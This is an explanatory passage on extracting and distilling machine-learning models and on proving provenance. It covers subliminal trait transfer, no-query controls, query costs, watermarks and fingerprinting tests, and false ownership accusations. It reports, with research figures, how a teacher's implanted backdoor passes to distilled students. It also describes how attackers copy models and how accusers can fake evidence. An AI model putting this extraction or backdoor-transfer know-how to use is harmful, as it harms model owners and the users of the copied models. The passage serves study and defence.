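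In another experiment, Cloud and others trained a digit classifier on pictures of random noise to match only a teacher's extra outputs, which didn't correspond to any digit. The student still recognised more than half of real handwritten digits, as long as it started from the same random weights as the teacher.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile in language models. LoRA is a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W₀* alone and adds a product of two thin matrices:

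$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

In LoRA, the *rank*, *r*, limits how complicated the change to the weights can be, and *α* sets its size. Nief and colleagues gave a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters a preference for an animal, then fine-tuned students on 10,000 number lists it generated. When the animal was the wolf, 8.9% of the student's answers mentioned it before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, 1.0% did at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA.

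The effect also depended on the hidden instructions placed before the question. Nief and colleagues had fine-tuned these students with Qwen's standard instruction, which begins by stating the model's name. When they left it out during the test, the figure for wolves never exceeded 13.1% at any rank. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA changes only while the model processed the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

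Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the digit classifiers showed the effect without LoRA, and because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes the GPT models in which Cloud and others reliably found it. But the evidence from both teams suggests that a rival who builds a language model from scratch would gain little from subliminal learning. It matters more if the target was fine-tuned from an openly available model and the rival starts from the same one. In that case, removing every suspicious sentence from the target's outputs wouldn't guarantee that the rival's model picks up none of the target's traits.

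### A tiny share of a web crawl

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens of web text, and the target generated one in every 10,000 of them. The resulting model depends on the target in a strict sense, because removing even a single page would slightly change some of the weights. If any difference were enough to make a model a copy, almost every recent language model would count as a copy of every popular chatbot that came before it.

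Even if only one token in 10,000 came from the target, a crawl of 10 trillion tokens would contain a billion such tokens, nearly seven times as many as the largest imitation set that Gudibande and others used. The developer's model would learn much less from each one, though, because the rest of the crawl comes from elsewhere, whereas an imitation model is fine-tuned almost entirely on the target's answers.

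Most of the target's text would also contain little information about the target. If a generated page says that Paris is the capital of France, the developer's model would have learned this from thousands of other pages anyway. The text is informative about *θ* only where it differs from what one would expect from the rest of the crawl. An experiment by Schrodi and others, which Nief and colleagues describe, illustrates this on a small scale. In the number lists, only the tokens on which the teacher's and the student's predictions differed carried the hidden trait. When the researchers left those tokens out of training, the effect vanished.

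A sensible threshold would therefore depend on how much of the surrogate's resemblance to the target would remain if the developer removed the target's outputs and trained again. The surrogate trained on the travel website's photographs would have no labels left to train on. The model trained on the web crawl would probably resemble the target almost as much as before, so calling the original model an extraction would add very little to a description of it.

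The share of the training data that came from the target isn't always enough to classify a case, because a developer can find out what is in a crawl and act on it. A developer who finds a million of the target's conversations in a crawl, and repeats them many times during training because they improve the model, is doing much the same as the people who collected transcripts from ShareGPT.

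## Measuring what the queries contribute

A researcher can measure how much the target's answers contribute to a surrogate's accuracy by training the surrogate again without them. Evaluations of extraction attacks often omit this step and report only the copy's accuracy. Suppose a team sends 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to a classifier that gets 95% of the test pictures right, trains a surrogate on the answers, and reports an accuracy of 92%. This result alone doesn't show that the team stole most of the target's ability, because CIFAR-10 comes with its own labels, and the same network trained on the same pictures with those labels might also reach 92%. If it does, the team could have reached that accuracy with data it already had, and the queries did not improve it.

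### The no-query control

The comparison model in this example is a *no-query control*. It has the same inputs, architecture and training budget as the surrogate, but its labels don't come from the target. The contribution of the queries is the difference in performance between the two models:

$$C=m\big(A(X,O(X))\big)-m\big(A(X,Y)\big)$$

Here *X* is the set of inputs, *O(X)* the target's answers to them, *Y* the labels from another source, *A* the training method and *m* the measure of performance, which can be task accuracy or fidelity. If the surrogate scores 92% and the control 80%, the queries contributed 12 percentage points. Training is partly random, so a difference of half a point between single runs may be noise, and averaging several runs of each model is better.

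The choice of *Y* can decide the result. For example, Truong and colleagues sent CIFAR-100 pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and those pictures had no correct labels for that task. A control without labels could only guess and would be right about 10% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the surrogate. A control that used labels from a public model such as CLIP would probably do much better than 10%, so the measured contribution of the queries would shrink. A researcher therefore has to say what labels the attacker could have got elsewhere.

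### When the attacker has the right pictures

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tried to separate the effect of the queries from the effect of the attacker's own data. They describe an adversary as a triple:

$$(\mathcal{D}_{\text{IND}},\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{OOD}},\ \Pi)$$

Published attacks differ in the adversary's in-distribution data (data from the same source as the target's training data), its data from elsewhere, and its policy for choosing which inputs to send. Because all three vary at once, when one attack does better than another, it is hard to tell whether the policy or the data made the difference.

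Their "baseline attacker" has only in-distribution data, a random part of the target's own training set. It queries the target with these inputs and trains a surrogate on the outputs, which give a probability for every class. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the training images and 92.09% with 50%, compared with the target's 95.54%. On MNLI, where the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the surrogate reached 77.85% with 10% of the data and 81.94% with 50%, compared with the target's 83.64%.

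Querying the target with other data mainly helped attackers who had little of its training data. Shafran and colleagues let the attacker send additional inputs until the number of queries equalled the size of the target's training set. For CIFAR-10, these inputs were random noise, photographs of house numbers or CIFAR-100 pictures. They also tested data-free extraction with a budget of 20 million queries. Additional queries improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training pictures, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of them.

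The name "baseline attacker" is a little misleading, because this attacker queries the target for every label. The no-query control is in another experiment in the same study. Shafran and colleagues trained the baseline attacker's network on the target's full probabilities, on its labels alone, and on the dataset's true labels, which require no queries. The results were nearly equal, so the queries contributed roughly nothing to accuracy. With 30% of the training data, the three networks also learned at about the same speed. The researchers conclude that, for an attacker with enough in-distribution data, the target is merely a "labeling oracle".

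They found exceptions where data was scarce. With 5% of the training set, the target's probabilities helped somewhat. An attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 images and a large supply of random noise reached 47.24% accuracy using full probabilities, but only 26.43% using labels alone. With 10% of the images, the figures were 82.56% and 81.31%.

The near equality is not very surprising, because the attacker's pictures came from the target's own training set. Networks like this one usually classify almost all their training pictures correctly, so the target's labels were probably almost identical to the true ones. Such networks also tend to put nearly all the probability on the right class for those pictures, which leaves little of the information about similar classes that Hinton and colleagues used. A fairer test would use pictures from the same source that were not in the target's training set.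 The target's labels for those would contain a few more errors, and its probabilities might be more informative.

Training a surrogate on the target's answers is still an extraction attack when the queries' contribution is zero, because the surrogate learns from those answers and would pick up the target's mistakes. The attack is unnecessary, though, since the attacker could have got what they copied without the target.

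### A target that misleads outside its own subject

Shafran and colleagues use a simple example to explain why pictures of house numbers can help an attacker copy a classifier of animals and vehicles. Their classifier separates points on a plane by a straight line, *y* = *αx*, and the attacker only cares about values of *x* between 20 and 80. Since the same line continues beyond that range, queries at *x* = 10 or *x* = 90 are just as useful as queries inside it, and two points are enough. Suppose instead that the boundary stays the same inside the range but follows a different line on each side. An attacker who doesn't know where the range begins and ends now has to estimate five numbers, which takes at least six queries. With two more pieces on each side, they have to estimate nine numbers, which takes at least ten queries.

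The researchers built a similar obstacle into real targets. The altered target answered normally when it was confident about an input. When its confidence fell below a threshold, a second program picked a class other than the one the input seemed to belong to, giving similar inputs the same class. The program then drew a false answer at random from a statistical model of the target's real outputs for that class, and the target returned it. An attacker couldn't easily tell these answers from real ones. Against the altered targets, the additional queries lost much of their value, and accuracy fell to near or below that of the baseline attacker. The effect was weaker for some of the MNLI attacks, because sentences from Wikipedia resemble the test sentences.

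This explains why unrelated data can work, since a network's behaviour on strange inputs normally reflects its behaviour on familiar ones. It doesn't show that such data is useless against an unaltered target. To support their argument, Shafran and colleagues estimate that only 0.00001% of random pictures fall within the CIFAR-10 target's domain. They count a picture as inside if the target is at least 90% confident about it at a softmax temperature of 2. At the normal temperature, 59% of random pictures count as inside, so the estimate mostly reflects how confident the target is about random pictures.

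### What a query is worth

Extraction for theft makes sense only if it costs less than building the model. Shafran and colleagues write each side's cost as

$$\text{cost}=n\,(p+c)$$

where *n* is the number of examples, *p* the price of a label and *c* the cost of collecting an example. They set *c* at zero for CIFAR-10, since anyone can download such pictures. At Amazon's price of $0.04 per label, labelling all 60,000 pictures costs $2,400.

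A data-free attack with 20 million queries breaks even at $2,400 / 20,000,000, or $0.00012 per query. An attacker who sends 3,000 in-distribution pictures, 5% of the dataset, breaks even at $0.80 per query. The difference suggests that having in-distribution pictures is worth far more to an attacker than designing clever queries.

But the two attacks don't produce equally accurate copies. Data-free extraction reached about 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the baseline attacker got 79.21% with 10% of the training pictures and would presumably do worse with 5%. To match 88%, it would need between 10% and 50% of the pictures. Even at 50%, which is 30,000 pictures by the same count, the break-even price is $0.08, more than 600 times the price for the data-free attack. The conclusion therefore holds under a fairer comparison, although the $0.80 figure doesn't. Data-free methods have also become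 more efficient. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), the surrogate reached 75% on CIFAR-10 after about 2 million queries, which would break even at $0.0012.

Another problem with the $0.80 figure is that it compares the price of a weak copy with the cost of labelling the data for a strong original. According to the three-way comparison, an attacker with 3,000 pictures would do about as well with true labels as with the target's, and 3,000 true labels at $0.04 each cost $120. Querying therefore saves money only if a query costs less than about $0.04. At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, using the target as a labelling oracle for the same 3,000 pictures would cost $1.50.

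The calculation changes again when data is expensive. Suppose each of 60,000 medical scans costs $10 to collect and label. The developer has spent $600,000, and a data-free attack with 20 million queries would cost the same at $0.03 per query. At Google's 2016 price, the attack would cost $10,000, if it worked as well on scans as on CIFAR-10. Shafran and colleagues make a similar exception for medical data, where there may be no cheaper source of labels.

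### A target with a billion pictures behind it

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker could use the same pictures and labels the target was trained on, but the target in case 1 was trained on far more data than the attacker had. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether an attacker could benefit from that target's billion Instagram training pictures without seeing any of them. They trained two kinds of network on the target's outputs for ImageNet pictures and, as no-query controls, trained the same networks on ImageNet's own labels.

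The results below give top-5 accuracy, the percentage of inputs for which the right class is among the model's five highest-ranked classes.

| Network | ImageNet pictures | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, surrogate | Fidelity, control | Fidelity, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10% | 81.86 | 82.71 | 82.95 | 84.18 |
| ResNet-200 | 10% | 83.50 | 84.81 | 84.96 | 86.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 92.45 | 93.00 | 93.93 | 94.64 |
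| ResNet-200 | 100% | 93.70 | 94.26 | 95.11 | 96.24 |

The queries helped in every row. With all 1.3 million pictures, they raised the larger network's accuracy by 0.56 points, closing about a sixth of the gap between ordinary training and the target's 97.2%. Jagielski and colleagues consider gains of this size significant for a task with 1,000 classes, and note that the best published result on ImageNet was improving by only about one point a year.

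The fidelity columns show why a control matters. A network that had never had any contact with the target reached 95.11% agreement with it. Without that control, 96.24% agreement with a secret model trained on a billion private pictures would seem to show a very successful theft.

Even these controls don't fully match the surrogates, because the surrogates learned from probabilities and the controls from plain labels. Probabilities can improve training even if they contain no knowledge. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports on more than 4,000 models, some of which had a sham teacher that gave every class the same probability. The largest gains in accuracy often came from the sham teacher, probably because such training discourages overconfidence. To rule this out, an experimenter could soften the control's labels too, for example by giving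 90% to the right class and dividing the rest equally among the others. Some of the 0.56 points might then disappear.

Jagielski and colleagues also used *rotation loss*, in which the network learns, alongside its main task, to tell which way up a picture is. This takes no labels, so the attacker can use all the pictures they didn't send to the target. The best surrogate trained this way on a tenth of the answers put the right class first for 64.5% of pictures. The control with rotation loss reached 62.5%, so the queries contributed 2.0 points. Comparing the surrogate with the control without rotation loss, which reached 61.2%, would overstate that contribution as 3.3 points.

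In a related experiment with CIFAR-10, the attacker sent 250 queries. Ordinary training on the answers gave 53.35% accuracy. MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled pictures, gave 87.98% with the same number of answers. The additional 35 points came from the attacker's own pictures and a better training method. The attack is efficient, but 250 true labels would cost $10 at $0.04 each and would probably work about as well.

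The benefit of a teacher also depends on how much other training the student gets. On ImageNet, the gain in accuracy was smaller with all the images than with a tenth of them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports more generally that distillation can beat ordinary training if the teacher is good enough, but that for any fixed teacher, ordinary training works better once the student has enough data or computing power. An attacker with plenty of labelled data could therefore get a worse model by querying the target than by training on that data directly.

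### Answers that are hard to get elsewhere

A person can label a picture of a truck in a few seconds, but would need much longer to write some of the answers language models give, such as a page of reasoning about a competition math problem. It wasn't clear whether correct reasoning from another source would have worked as well as S1, the collection of reasoning by a Gemini model. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to this in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*.

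The researchers collected solutions to 50 difficult problems from several sources, including QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, and volunteers who had all competed in mathematics. The volunteers wrote out their thinking in detail and revised their solutions three times to make them more useful for training. The researchers then fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set of solutions and tested it on 256 other competition problems.

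| Source of the solutions | Number of solutions | Correct answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 19.29% |
| Volunteers, four versions | 50 each | 3.88% to 5.51% |
| Volunteers' last version after editing by a language model | 50 each | 7.82% and 10.03% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not reason at length | 2,499 to 4,953 | 11.10% to 12.36% |

The volunteers' solutions provide a no-query control with the same problems and the same base model. QwQ's answers contributed almost 14 points over the best of the volunteers' four versions, which is very different from the CIFAR-10 result. The volunteers' solutions also took experts several rounds of writing. The difference is only 7 points against solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though this control had at least 50 times as many solutions. That model isn't the target, so an attacker could use its answers without extracting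 anything from QwQ.

It's less clear that the student learned much about QwQ in particular. As with S1, the examples may mostly have changed how the base model approaches problems, which is how Du and colleagues interpret the gain. The same training didn't work on versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, perhaps because they were less capable to begin with. The examples improved accuracy a lot, but they may have passed little information from QwQ to the student.

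A developer without a teacher can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct final answers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes applying this directly to a base model, typically with tens of thousands of problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares two models that started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 could solve problems that the base model couldn't, whereas the one trained by reinforcement learning could solve only problems that the base model could also solve. This suggests that the teacher supplied something new, but the comparison isn't a matched control because the two models also differ in their data and training method.

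*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) avoids the problem of alternative sources by measuring a behavior that students could have learned only from the teacher. The teacher has a *backdoor*, an implanted behavior that appears when the input contains a particular trigger. On the study's backdoor score, Qwen students without the teacher averaged 0.013, students trained on the teacher's text averaged 0.398, and fully distilled students, which also learned from its logits, averaged 0.513. Text alone therefore accounted for 77% of the gain from full distillation. For Llama students, the scores were 0.030, 0.108 and 0.190, and text accounted for 49%. A backdoor is a much better measure than accuracy of what came from the target, because students without the teacher score close to zero.

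### Surrogates that were capable to begin with

A further complication in many attacks on language models is that the surrogate has already had some training before the attack starts. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the same models, question pool and budget of 1,000 queries for each. Earlier studies had not matched these conditions. The six surrogates averaged between 55.80% and 61.12% on a set of tests.

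All six surrogates began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, but the comparison of attacks doesn't include that model's scores before the attack. Meta's own evaluation gave it 84.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After the attacks, the surrogates scored between 77.48% and 86.05%. Meta may have used different prompts, so this is only a rough check, but the queries may have contributed almost nothing to these scores. More queries didn't reliably help either. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries, accuracy stayed stable for one attack, improved slightly for another and fell for the other two they tested.

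*DistillGuard* (2026) also uses a student that can already follow instructions, on the grounds that a real attacker would start with one. That is realistic, but it makes controls more important. For a language model, the evaluation needs both the starting model's score and its score after fine-tuning on the same questions with answers from a source other than the target.

The measured contribution also depends on how well the attacker uses the answers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) studied defences that alter a teacher's reasoning to make it less useful for training. Against one such defence, a student that gave every example equal weight scored 34% on GSM8K, while a student that used the same answers but gave more weight to the most useful examples scored 52%. If a no-query control had scored 45%, the queries would appear to have lowered the first student's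 score by 11 points and raised the second's by 7. A researcher who wants to show that an attack is harmless therefore has to try more than one way of training.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of extraction should report the control's accuracy and fidelity alongside the surrogate's, averaged over several runs. It should also report where the control's labels came from and what they would cost, and describe the attacker's own data in as much detail as the attack. "100,000 public photographs" could mean pictures from the target's training set or pictures of unrelated things, and Shafran and colleagues' results depend heavily on which it is.

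The number of queries is more informative when compared with the size of the target's training set. *Attackers Can Do Better* uses a "query score", which is the number of queries divided by the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, a data-free attack with 20 million queries has a score of 400, and the baseline attacker with 10% of the pictures has a score of 0.1. For language models, the count should include answers the attacker discarded. Du and colleagues generated 512 solutions per problem with QwQ and kept one correct solution to each, so their 50 training examples took 25,600 answers.

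A single accuracy figure at the end of an attack also doesn't show how many queries the surrogate needed to reach it. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), a review of attacks that use a model's explanations of its answers, recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. It also recommends that researchers define what they count as a query, because producing one explanation can require many evaluations of the target. Adding the no-query control to the graph as a horizontal line would show at what point, if any, the target's answers begin to give the attacker something that the attacker's own labels would not.

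## Telling a copy from an independently trained model

Whether a model was extracted depends on how it was built, but a company that suspects a copy can usually see only how the finished model behaves. A researcher can measure what queries to the original model contribute by training a second model without them. The company can't do that, so it has to infer from the suspect model's answers how it was trained.

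The usual approach is a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the suspect model's builder trained it independently. The accuser chooses a measurement, works out what values independent models would give, and checks whether the suspect's value is too extreme to fit among them. The *p-value* is the probability that an independent model would give a value at least that extreme. It isn't the probability that the suspect is independent, which also depends on how common copying is among the models people test.

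The main difficulty is knowing how closely independently trained models resemble the target. A model trained on the same public data as the target will resemble it more than most other models do, so a careless test will wrongly identify it as a copy. Agreement with the target doesn't prove copying on its own, since independently trained models share many of their errors.

Some provenance tests check whether a model was fine-tuned from the target's weights, others whether it depends in any way on the training run that produced the target, and others whether it was trained on the target's outputs. The tests below are for language models, the focus of most recent work.

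### Descent by fine-tuning

Suppose a startup downloads an open model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test for this situation:

1. The tester draws short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues it with "be".
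2. The tester sends the prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the suspect. Each model returns its most likely next token.
3. The tester calculates how often the suspect agrees with the possible parent, and how often it agrees with each control.
4. The tester reports descent only if the suspect is significantly closer to the possible parent than to every control, after a correction for running several tests at once.

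For example, the suspect might agree with the possible parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts (40%) and with the closest control on 1,050 (35%). The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 percentage points, so the 5-point gap is four standard errors. Random choice of prompts alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 100,000.

That rules out luck with the prompts, but not independent training. The null hypothesis in step 4 is only that the suspect is no closer to the possible parent than to a control, and shared training data can make this false without any copying. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of two independent medical diagnosis models that answer alike because they serve the same field.

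The test needs only text answers from the suspect. On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, using 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were right (precision), and it caught 80% to 90% of the derived models (recall). More prompts increased recall but reduced precision. On the more varied benchmark, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 changed recall from 56% to 77% and precision from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test picks up weaker similarities, which are more often unrelated to descent.

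These figures are for the harder task of finding the parent among all the base models in the benchmark. When the tester named one possible parent in advance, precision was close to 100%. Precision also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four, picked at random, it fell to 55% on one benchmark and below 10% on the other.

Precision also depends on which models are tested. Suppose a test catches 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 5% of independent ones. Among 100 of each, it flags 85 models correctly and 5 wrongly, a precision of 94%. Among 20 derived models and 380 independent ones, it flags 17 correctly and 19 wrongly, a precision of 47%. A company that tests every competitor is probably closer to the second situation.

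To separate related models from unrelated ones more clearly, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which the source model gives the same wrong answer however the options are ordered, and unrelated models seldom give that answer. In one illustration, a related model matched the source on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 21. With 40 selected questions, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs while flagging 1% of unrelated ones. The tester needs the source model's scores to select the questions, but only text answers from the suspect. Like those of Nikolić and colleagues, the results assume that the suspect's provider isn't trying to evade the test.

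### Dependence on one training run

An accuser can avoid the problem of shared data by looking for something random that an independent builder could not have reproduced. The order of the training data is one candidate. Developers normally shuffle their data, so even a rival with the same documents would almost certainly train on them in a different order.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the fact that language models remember recent training examples slightly better than older ones. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which traces of earlier writing survive under the new.) The owner of the target takes a random sample of its training texts and finds out how probable the suspect considers each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others for any model, so the owner divides by the probability that an independent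 reference model gives the same text. The last step is to check whether the results increase with the text's position in the training order. The test statistic is

$$\rho\left(\log\frac{g(x_i)}{g_0(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

where *g(xᵢ)* is the suspect's probability for text *i*, *g₀(xᵢ)* the reference model's, *tᵢ* the text's position in the order, and *ρ* the rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists have the same ranking and about 0 if they are unrelated.

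The correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1 for the unmodified base models, but a large sample makes them convincing. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. If the owner really shuffled the data, the p-value is exact whatever the data contained, because the order of the shuffle has no effect on an independently trained model.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that others had fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Three of the six escaped detection because fine-tuning had damaged them, making them much worse at predicting ordinary text. The paper's main text gives the sample for the Pythia models as 100,000 tokens, but the appendix gives it as 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens. The test works best if the suspected model's API returns probabilities, but the owner of the original model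 can estimate these from text answers.

The test works where a similarity test might fail. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can give more similar outputs than a model and its own fine-tuned descendant. Some Pythia models were trained on a large text collection, and others on the same collection with duplicates removed, in a different order. For the 12-billion-parameter model trained on the full collection, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for the model's own training order and 0.95 for the other order.

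The test also revealed an error in one model's documentation, which said the model was trained on the deduplicated collection. The test found no correlation with the order of that collection, but a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the collection with duplicates.

A positive result shows that a model depends on the owner's training order, but not necessarily on the owner's weights. The developers of Pythia trained models of several sizes on the same data in the same order, and those with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters all correlate with that order, although none was derived from another. A rival could therefore follow a published training order and test positive without having used the owner's model. This is hardly a concern for a commercial developer who keeps the order secret.

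The null hypothesis here is close to the condition in the argument from information flow, that the surrogate would have been the same whatever the target's parameters were. The training order is one of the random choices that determined those parameters, so in principle the test could also flag a surrogate trained on the target's answers. But all the derivatives that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested started from the target's weights, so a negative result does not prove that a builder never used the target's outputs.

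### Training on marked answers

The owner can also put randomness into the answers. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, build on a text watermark by Kirchenbauer and others:

1. The owner picks a secret key. For every pair of preceding tokens, the key selects a random half of the vocabulary as the "green list".
2. When the target writes an answer, the owner's software makes green tokens slightly more likely than they would otherwise be.
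3. Someone trains a student on the answers, and the student picks up a faint preference for green tokens.
4. The owner gives the suspect many pieces of text to continue and measures how often the next token is green.

Without the watermark, the green share should be close to one half. If it is *g* over *n* texts, each ending in a different pair of tokens, the p-value is at most

$$e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

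A green share of 52% over 10,000 texts gives *e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The null hypothesis is that the suspect's answers are independent of the key, so using the same public data as the owner does not raise a builder's chance of being flagged, as long as the data contained none of the marked answers.

The original watermark favours all green tokens equally. Xu and colleagues use a small stand-in student to decide which ones are worth favouring. The bonus for token *t* is proportional to

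$$q_t\,(G_t-L)$$

where *q_t* is the stand-in's probability for the token, *G_t* is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and *L* is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives "sum" a probability of 0.6, "total" 0.3 and "aardvark" almost nothing, and the last two are the only green tokens with any probability. Then "total" gets a bonus of 0.21, "sum" a penalty of 0.18, and "aardvark" practically no bonus. The older method would push the target towards "aardvark" just as hard as towards "total", which damages the answers and teaches the student little.

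To measure the error rates, Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked answers to school mathematics problems and 100 on unmarked answers from the same teacher. The most realistic test used only the suspect's text, and the student's design differed from the stand-in's. It detected 55% of the marked students at a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked ones, compared with 24% for the older watermark. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The teacher also solved fewer problems when the mark was stronger, 67% at this strength compared with about 80% with a weaker mark.

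The 100 students trained on unmarked answers count as negatives here, though they also learned from the teacher. The test detects only distillation from watermarked answers, so it would miss a model trained on answers collected before the owner introduced the watermark. The watermark is also harder to detect when only part of the training data carries it.

### Why the controls matter

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put a watermark into the model's weights, so that it remains even if a thief runs the model with their own software. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The owner trains three secret experts to favour a secret quarter of the vocabulary. To test a suspicious text, the owner runs it through their own copy of the model, finds the places where those experts would have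 been active, and counts the green tokens that follow. The test then compares this count with what the unmarked model would be expected to produce.

Students can inherit this watermark even if they contain no experts. The researchers had two watermarked teacher models each continue 40,000 snippets of web text, then fine-tuned an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each teacher's continuations. The test flagged 79.2% of one student's texts and 81.1% of the other's. It flagged only 1.4% and 1.3% of the texts from control students, which were trained the same way on continuations from the unwatermarked teachers. Those rates are slightly above the 1% the test was set to allow.

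The excess is small. In a sample of about 1,000 texts, a true rate of 1% would often produce 13 or 14 false alarms by chance, and the reported rates are the highest among several versions of the watermark. Still, te Lintelo and colleagues recommend that owners testing distilled students include control students when setting the threshold.

A control student has the same teacher, prompts and training method as the marked student and differs only in the watermark. If the test flagged both equally often, it would be detecting something other than the watermark, such as a style that both had picked up from the teacher.

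The choice of innocent texts used to set the threshold can greatly affect how often the test makes false accusations. When the researchers set the threshold using only texts by one unmarked model, the test flagged about 0.9% of that model's texts but 4.7% of human texts and 4.5% of texts by a harmlessly fine-tuned version of the same model. An accuser using that threshold would have claimed a 1% error rate but made false accusations more than four times as often on the human and fine-tuned texts. The researchers therefore set a threshold for each of four kinds of innocent text and used the strictest. Even with the strictest threshold, the test flagged up to 5.5% of texts by innocent models that always chose the most likely next token.

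These rates are for single texts of about 300 tokens. An accuser who can get more text from the same suspect can distinguish a marked student from a control much more reliably. Given 20 texts from each, the test would flag about 16 from the student and usually none from the control.

### Mistaken and dishonest accusations

*Dataset inference*, which Maini and others proposed in 2021, uses the target's training data to test whether a suspect model is a copy. A model tends to do better on examples it was trained on than on new ones from the same source, and a copy may inherit some of this advantage. The owner therefore compares the suspect's behavior on the target's private training data with its behavior on similar data that was not used to train the target. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that this second dataset has to stay secret, because a thief could otherwise train on it and remove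 the difference.

Szyller and others, in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that dataset inference can wrongly flag an independent model as a copy when its training data comes from the same source as the target's, even if the two datasets don't overlap. They proved that this can happen in a simple setting and confirmed it in experiments where the tester saw only the suspect model's answers. The method's p-values didn't prevent these false positives because the test compared the suspect models with the wrong sort of independent model.

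The test can also lead to a false accusation when both models were trained on the same public data. If the target's developer and the builder both used ImageNet, the builder's model will do better on those pictures because it was trained on them too. The test would correctly detect the shared data but wrongly identify the model as a copy. The Brown researchers who replicated GPT-2 could have faced such an accusation, since they had collected many of the same web pages as OpenAI.

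An accuser may also cheat. Many ownership tests ask the accuser to present inputs that get the same unusual answers from the target and the suspect model. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Jian Liu and others showed how a dishonest accuser can manufacture this evidence. The accuser prepares adversarial examples that fool their own model, and these often cause the same mistakes in an independently trained one. The attack worked against Amazon's Rekognition service, which was not a copy of the researchers' model.

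Tests based on randomness are vulnerable too if the accuser can choose the random order or key after gaining access to the suspect model. An accuser could measure the probability that a rival's model assigns to each of 100,000 documents, sort the documents by that probability, and present the result as the order in which they trained their own model. The p-value would be extremely small. Likewise, someone who tries 1,000 watermark keys on an innocent model can expect a few to give p-values below 0.01. The owner can prevent this by depositing the order or key with a third party, or publishing a cryptographic hash of it, before the suspect model exists.

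*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers another reply, a method that tests whether all the models in a pool of possible ancestors are equally far from the suspect. If one is significantly closer, the method adds it to the "provenance set" and repeats the test on the rest until it finds no more differences. In an experiment with 50 candidates, two of which were true ancestors, the set included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

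Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such results to defend themselves against false infringement claims. The experiment is encouraging, but the formal guarantee is only that, with enough prompts, the set will contain every true ancestor with a probability of at least 95%. A method that always returned all 50 candidates would meet this guarantee. An innocent developer needs a limit on the chance that the set includes a model they never used. The proof that the method finds exactly the right set assumes that true ancestors are always closer to the suspect model than unrelated models are. A developer accused because of shared public data would dispute that assumption.

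### What an independent developer can show

The best defence is a record of how the model was trained. The builder in case 3 could keep the list of pictures, the source of the labels, the random starting weights, the order of training and copies of the weights saved during training. An expert could then download ImageNet, check the labels and repeat the part of the training between two saved copies. The result should be close to the second copy but not identical, because graphics processors vary slightly in how they do arithmetic. Jia and others proposed a formal version of this, called proof of learning, in 2021. Others soon found ways to forge such records, so it helps if the builder deposited the records before the dispute began.

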